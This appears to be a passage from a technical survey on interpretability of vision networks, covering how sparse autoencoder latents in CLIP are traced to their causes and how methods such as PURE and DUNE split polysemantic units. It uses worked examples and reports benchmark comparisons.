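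Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a real case much like this one in CLIP. A latent they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor. They worked backwards through the autoencoder and the transformer to estimate how much each patch of the input image contributed to that activation, and traced it to spilled pills. They report that the latent is active only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. Its top images would show both, but someone would have to remove one of them to learn that both are necessary.

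To test the tracing method, the researchers started with a blank image and added the original image's patches one at a time. Adding patches in order of calculated responsibility, highest first, restored the latent's activation much faster than starting with the patches where the latent was most active. Ordering by responsibility helped a little even for latents that were active in the expected place. A mostly blank image is unlike anything in CLIP's training data, but this problem affected both orderings.

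Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, few latents were active away from their causes. The share of such latents peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where they often had abstract meanings such as "three" or a knight in armour. A follow-up by Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, extended the approach to convolutional networks and to influences between concepts in different layers.

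### Latents with local and global information

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measured a related property without tracing causes. They cut two crops from an image, one shifted by a single patch, so that most patches had identical pixels but slightly different surroundings and positions. They then measured how far a latent's activity moved across the area the crops shared, as a fraction of that area's diagonal, and averaged this over the five images that activated the latent most.

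In CLIP-B/16, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of about 18.4. If a latent's activity moves three patches across and four down, the distance is 5 and the score is 5/18.4, or about 0.27. Ro and colleagues set the boundary for this model at 0.14, at the edge of a large group of low-scoring latents. They treat latents below the boundary as carrying local information and those above it as carrying global context.

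By this rule, 29% of the latents in CLIP-B/16 were global, as were 15% and 32% in two larger versions. Global latents were most active on a few patches with unusually large activation vectors. Such patches tend to appear in plain background areas, and earlier work had linked them to information about the whole image. The example images for global latents often looked less consistent than those for local latents. A latent with scattered activity and puzzling images may therefore represent the whole scene rather than a feature located in its active patches.

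The researchers then removed each group's contribution and trained simple classifiers on what remained. In CLIP-B/16, removing the local latents lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% and more than halved the score for labelling each pixel. Removing the global latents slightly improved both. The comparison favours the local group because it contained more than twice as many latents. The ImageNet pattern did not hold in the version of CLIP with the highest image resolution, where removing the local latents raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%.

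The score measures whether a latent's activity stays in place, not what drives it. A latent for a roaring face could stay on the mouth in both crops and still depend on the eyes and nose, as Han and colleagues found for one in CLIP. Using the crops to find suspicious latents and then tracing what drives them would be more informative than either method alone.

### Useful directions without unique ones

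Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a sparse autoencoder's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of the features the network truly uses. On this view, researchers should judge a latent by what it lets them predict or change.

Several applications don't depend on whether another training run would find the same direction. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) explains latents by activating them one at a time, as in the blank-image test on LLaVA, and the model's answer describes the latent's effect either way. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* defends latents as a way to form hypotheses that people can then try to disprove by editing the network's activations.

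Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used latents to control further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet changed CLIP so much that only 19% of the latents active before were still active afterwards. Their method penalizes changes that the autoencoder's directions cannot express, and the activation of latents that were inactive on the same image before fine-tuning. To recognize a fire truck, for example, the network can strengthen "ladder" and weaken "red paint", but the penalties discourage it from adding new features.

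The method matched or exceeded the best existing ones on ImageNet and on altered versions of its images. But Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty on any change to CLIP's image vectors already gives most of the robustness. The particular directions therefore improve performance only modestly, though they also show which concepts changed. A different run's directions might work just as well. This supports the pragmatic view but is not evidence that any one latent is a feature of the network.

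The dispute matters most when someone wants to remove a feature or claim that the network lacks one. Deleting a latent for red cars might leave the network's representation of cars largely intact, and a training run might not find a latent for a feature that the network has.

An experiment could help to settle a disagreement between two runs. In the example of the plane, one run's direction at 60 degrees lies halfway between the other run's directions at 0 and 120. If the network uses the directions at 0 and 120 degrees as separate features, changing the activations along either should affect one thing, such as the evidence for a single class, while changing them along the direction at 60 degrees should affect both things. If both runs' directions have equally specific effects, the plane is a better unit of description than any direction in it. The most convincing candidates for single features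 would be latents that reappear across seeds and dictionary sizes, have specific effects on later layers, and stop activating when the supposed cause is removed from the image.

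## Splitting a polysemantic unit by its incoming weights

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped someone would find a way of "unfolding" a network, replacing its polysemantic units with units that each have one feature. Sparse autoencoders replace a whole layer's units with learned directions, but they reproduce the layer only approximately. Since 2023, other researchers have started from a single polysemantic unit and tried to separate its facets. The most recent methods do this without changing the network's output.

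### A direction for each group of images

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied a late layer of InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1, in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most and recorded the average activation of each of the layer's 2,048 channels for every image. They grouped images with similar activations, removed outliers and averaged the activations in each group to get a direction in activation space.

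Channel 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes. Its optimized picture was unreadable, but the pictures for the two new directions were clearer. One showed round shapes with a hollow for a stem, and the other showed large green areas like playing fields. In a small test, eight people always found the image that did not belong with the others.

The study also reports that the images in a group align much better with their new direction than with the channel's axis. This is weak evidence, because the average of a set of vectors always points in the direction that gives them the highest mean projection.

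The number of directions depends on the threshold for how different two groups must be to stay separate. Channel 1 responded to underwater scenes. At a threshold of 15, the method found one direction for general scenes such as coral and another for scuba divers. Above 17, it merged the two directions.

### Grouping responses by their causes

A layer's activations describe everything in an image, including things that have nothing to do with the unit. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. The images that activated it had quite different layer activations because some contained airplanes and others boats.

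PURE therefore groups images by what caused the unit to respond. For unit $k$ and each unit $i$ in the layer before it, the method calculates

$$R_i = A_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are activations. As in faceted visualization, this product of activation and gradient estimates the contribution of unit $i$. An airplane that does not affect the unit adds nothing to these contributions. The method then divides the unit's top 100 images into a preset number of clusters, usually two.

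In three ResNets, splitting units by their incoming weights gave more visually consistent groups, as measured by CLIP, than clustering the activations. It separated printed letters from orcas in one unit and a hairy dog from a maze in another. Most units in the layer studied looked fairly monosemantic. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 units separated much more clearly than the rest. O'Mahony and colleagues had found some polysemanticity in most of the channels they analysed, but they used a different network and standard.

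*Circuit Insights* (2025) applies the same idea to learned features in language models. It samples from the whole range of activations, because a description based on top examples depends on which kind of input happens to appear among them.

PURE's separated neurons are "virtual". The method can assign a new image to one of a unit's clusters, but the network still has only the original unit. There is no separate activation for each facet that an optimizer could maximize to make a picture.

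### Rewriting a channel's weights

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) put the separated parts into the network. They looked for channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 that mattered for at least two ImageNet classes. For each class, they averaged the contributions of the previous layer's channels to the channel. If the averages for two classes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, they called the channel polysemantic.

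They then made two copies of the channel. From the first copy, they removed the incoming weights that mattered mainly for the second class, and from the second copy, those that mattered mainly for the first. Both copies keep the weights that aren't specific to either class, so those weights count twice. The network recovers the original activation by subtracting a third channel that contains only these shared weights.

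Channel 1660 responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and the similarity between its two averages was 0.47. Its optimized picture mixed parts of both. After the split, one picture showed mainly clocks and the other mainly cauliflower, although the clock picture still had faint cauliflower patterns. The researchers suggest that these patterns came from the shared weights.

Across all the split channels, each part averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation on images of its own class, and slightly below zero on images of the other class. A part can exceed 100% because the other part's negative value offsets the excess.

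The method needs class labels and separates only two concepts at a time. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.5 by hand, after checking that nearly all class pairs below it had unrelated names in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

### How DUNE divides a unit

*DUNE* removes the need for labels and allows any number of parts. It splits a unit with incoming weights $W$ and bias $b$ (a constant added to the weighted sum) as follows:

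1. **Collect strong responses.** Record the image positions where the unit is most active. In the main experiment, these were 400,000 positions from the ImageNet training images, sampled at two positions per image. That is roughly the top sixth of the sample, so it can include fairly weak responses.
2. **Calculate the contributions.** At each position, calculate the contribution vector $c = W \odot q$, where $q$ is the previous layer's activation vector, and rescale it to length 1.
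3. **Find the clusters.** Group the contribution vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves ambiguous points out. By default, a cluster needs at least 1,000 positions, so the method can miss a rare facet. If there is only one cluster, the unit stays whole.
4. **Divide the weights.** Average each cluster to get a typical pattern, and create one subunit for each. If an earlier unit contributes clearly more to one pattern than to the others, that subunit gets the whole weight. If several patterns stand out together, their subunits share the weight equally. If none stands out, all subunits get an equal share.
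5. **Add the subunits.** Sum their values before applying any activation function.

A margin $\rho$ between 0 and 1 defines "clearly more". With two subunits, the smaller contribution must be less than $\rho$ times the larger one. The method tries 20 values of $\rho$ for each unit and keeps the one that best separates the subunits' responses to their clusters.

The subunits' weights add up to $W$, and their biases $b_s$ add up to $b$. The sum of all subunits is therefore

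$$\sum_s (w_s \cdot q + b_s) = \Bigl(\sum_s w_s\Bigr)\cdot q + \sum_s b_s = W \cdot q + b,$$

which is the original unit's value for every possible input.

### A cat-and-car unit with four weights

Suppose a unit receives input from four earlier units, for whiskers, fur, headlights and paired bright spots. Its weights are 2, 1, 2 and 1, and its bias is −1. A cat activates the units for whiskers, fur and bright spots at 1, while a car activates those for headlights and bright spots. The contributions are

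$$c_{\text{cat}} = (2, 1, 0, 1) \qquad c_{\text{car}} = (0, 0, 2, 1).$$

After rescaling, these become (0.82, 0.41, 0, 0.41) and (0, 0, 0.89, 0.45). Their cosine similarity is only 0.18, so cats and cars form separate clusters. With $\rho = 0.5$, whiskers and fur go to the cat subunit and headlights to the car subunit. The contributions of the bright spots are too similar to assign to either, so the subunits share that weight:

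| Input | Original weight | Cat subunit | Car subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Headlights | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Paired bright spots | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.625 | −0.375 |

The method gives each subunit a fraction of the bias equal to its average share of the weights. The cat subunit's shares here are 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, so it gets 0.625 of the bias.

For a cat, the subunits have values of 2.875 and 0.125, which add up to the original 3. For a car, they have values of −0.125 and 2.125, which add up to the original 2. If an image has room for only one object, the original unit's picture would show a cat, because 3 is higher than 2. The car subunit's picture would show a car, so splitting the unit reveals the hidden facet.

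The ReLU has to come after the sum. Applying it to each subunit first would replace −0.125 with 0 and give a total of 2.125 for a car instead of 2.

### Comparison on DINOv2

The researchers tested the method on the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer trained without labels. Most of the methods they compared used eight times as many directions as the layer has units. One of these was Semi-NMF, a form of matrix factorization that allows negative entries in the directions.

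In the table below, *coherence* is the average similarity among the 100 images that activate a unit most, weighted toward stronger activations. *Description* measures how well a single named concept predicts a unit's activation on new images, as a correlation multiplied by 100. *Judges* is the share of comparisons a method won when three vision-language models chose between two sets of nine top images.

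| Method | Coherence | Description | Judges | ImageNet accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8% | 84.3% | – |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1% | 78.3% | 77.3 |
| Basic autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 35.3% | 77.6% | 13.3 |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 47.4% | 82.2% | 81.2 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 55.8% | 81.3% | 86.9 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57.0% | 82.9% | 78.1 |
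| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 66.9% | 84.3% | 91.7 |

DUNE has the highest coherence in the table, but this measure is biased towards some ways of choosing directions. The researchers also tried clustering the layer's activations and using the cluster centres as directions, much as O'Mahony and colleagues did. That gave a coherence of 80.1 but a description score of only 25.7. The coherence score compares images by the same activations that this method clusters, which partly explains the high value.

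The description score also covers weaker responses. DUNE's lead over the archetypal autoencoder is about as large as the variation between its own runs, so the two are practically tied. A score of 34.1 is also low in absolute terms, because a correlation of 0.34 means that a single concept accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a typical subunit's activation.

The judges preferred Semi-NMF by a clear margin, but they saw only the top nine images, which can look consistent even when weaker responses differ. Semi-NMF's examples were clean, but it lost a lot of information, reproducing just 57% of the variation in the layer's activations and lowering accuracy by six percentage points. On a transformer trained with labels, the order reversed: DUNE won 79% of comparisons and Semi-NMF won 47%.

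DUNE's accuracy equals the original network's because the subunits always add up to the original units. This is useful for editing the network, but it isn't evidence that the subunits match features, because a random division of the weights would preserve accuracy just as well. In the researchers' test, random divisions had a coherence of 35.7 and a description score of 13.4, close to the raw units. Adding more parts therefore did little by itself, and the gains come from how the method groups the weights.

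The stability figures measure how similar the directions are when researchers repeat a method on the same data. The autoencoders started from different random weights each time, while DUNE has no such weights, so the test was harder for the autoencoders. DUNE's score is below 100 because its clustering varied slightly even with identical inputs. The figures do not measure whether a different set of photographs would give the same subunits.

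DUNE did less well on some other networks. On the larger DINOv2-L/14, it came third of six with the judges, and the archetypal autoencoder had a better description score, 37.2 against 30.2. On ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE came fourth, and its description score of 18.5 was barely above the raw units' 18.2, while the best autoencoder scored 33.0. DUNE still had the highest coherence on both networks.

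### Removing an object from a caption

The researchers also tested whether switching off subunits could remove one object from a model's description of an image. They used LLaVA-OneVision, which answers questions about images, and 2,955 pairs of a photograph and an object in it.

For each pair, they asked a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and estimated how much each subunit shifted the answer towards "Yes" over "No". They then suppressed the subunits with the largest shifts towards "Yes" and had the model describe the image again. They used a language model to check whether the new caption still mentioned the object.

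With one setting, suppressing DUNE's subunits removed the object from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects named in the original captions. At a similar rate of removal, the Matching Pursuit autoencoder kept 60% and the original units kept 41%. The subunits therefore allowed more precise edits than whole units, but only modestly more precise than the best autoencoder.

The score does not penalize new mistakes. In one example, suppressing the subunits for "dog" replaced the dog in the caption with a bird. In another, a train became a tractor. Both count as successful removals. The test also suppresses many subunits together, so it does not confirm what any one of them represents.

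### Left-facing and right-facing dog heads

Grouping responses by their causes can also split a single concept, as the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 illustrates.

The pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads stay separate for three layers and inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the difference between them. The researchers call the pattern of detecting two cases separately and then joining them in one unit "unioning over cases".

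The combination also depends on position. The area where a head activates the final unit extends in a different direction for each pathway, so that the snouts meet at the same point. The network forms a separate detector for each direction before combining them, rather than responding from the start to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. It likewise detects cars separately before mixing them with dogs.

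Suppose the final unit has a weight of 1 from each pathway. A left-facing head has the contribution vector (1, 0) and a right-facing head has (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, lower than the 0.18 for the cat and the car. DUNE would probably split this unit into two subunits, although a person would say it represents one concept, a dog's head. In the real circuit, some inputs bypass the two pathways, so the contribution vectors would overlap somewhat.

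Hesse and colleagues' method would be less likely to make this mistake, because it averages contributions over whole classes. If half the poodles and half the beagles face left, both breeds average (0.5, 0.5), so their similarity is 1. But the method could still misclassify a unit for wheels. If the network recognized bicycle wheels by their spokes and car wheels by their hubcaps, the two classes would have different averages, and the method would classify the unit as polysemantic.

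The number of subunits is therefore not a count of unrelated features. With a setting that produced about four subunits per unit on average, DUNE split 673 of the 768 units (88%) in DINOv2's last layer, but not all of these are necessarily polysemantic. Foote, whose method for language models also groups responses by weighted inputs, points out that a neuron can have related but distinct features as well as unrelated ones.

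Similar inputs do not guarantee a single feature either. If a unit in the previous layer already responds to both cats and cars, a later unit that copies it will receive the same contributions for both. The method would not split the later unit, although it is just as polysemantic as the earlier one. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering full circuits instead of only the previous layer's contributions, which could separate features whose circuits differ only in earlier layers.

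They also describe a unit that it is unclear whether to split. Unit 271 of ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and dog ears, apparently because both are triangular. CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills, but the contributions were similar for both. The researchers ask whether a method should separate what looks different to people or what the network processes differently. If the aim is to explain the network, it seems right to separate only what the network processes differently, so the unit should stay whole unless an earlier layer had mixed the two.

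Later layers could help show whether the facets are separate features. They receive only the sum of the subunits, so the unit's activation alone doesn't indicate which facet was present. To distinguish cats from cars, the network has to combine the unit with others that respond to only one of them. Later layers might treat left-facing and right-facing heads alike. Researchers could test this by raising the unit's activation on images of each facet and comparing the effects. Different effects would support treating the facets as separate features, while equal effects would suggest that the network uses them as one.

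### The costs of an exact split

DUNE splits each unit separately, so subunits from different units can represent the same concept. If fifty units each carry part of a car feature, the method may produce fifty car subunits. Removing the duplicates would shorten the list, but the remaining subunits would no longer add up to the original units. Switching off one of the remaining subunits would remove only part of the feature, as with whole units.

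DUNE's description of each image is also dense. Most of the autoencoders in the comparison describe an image patch with about 20 active latents. DUNE gives a value to each of roughly 6,100 subunits, and many of these values are small or negative. In the four-weight example, even the car subunit has a value of 0.125 for a cat. Ignoring the small values makes the description shorter but no longer exact.

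The method currently works only for layers that compute simple weighted sums at each position, which excludes attention heads and convolutions with larger windows. Splitting one layer of DINOv2-B/14 took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor, though the researchers had not optimized the code. The split network took about 17% longer to run than the original.

The researchers acknowledge that their scores are indirect and may not show whether a subunit represents a single concept. Nobody in the study predicted how a subunit would respond to new images, as people did for ordinary units in the forced-choice experiments. Such a test would be especially informative if it included images from the facets that the split assigned to other subunits.
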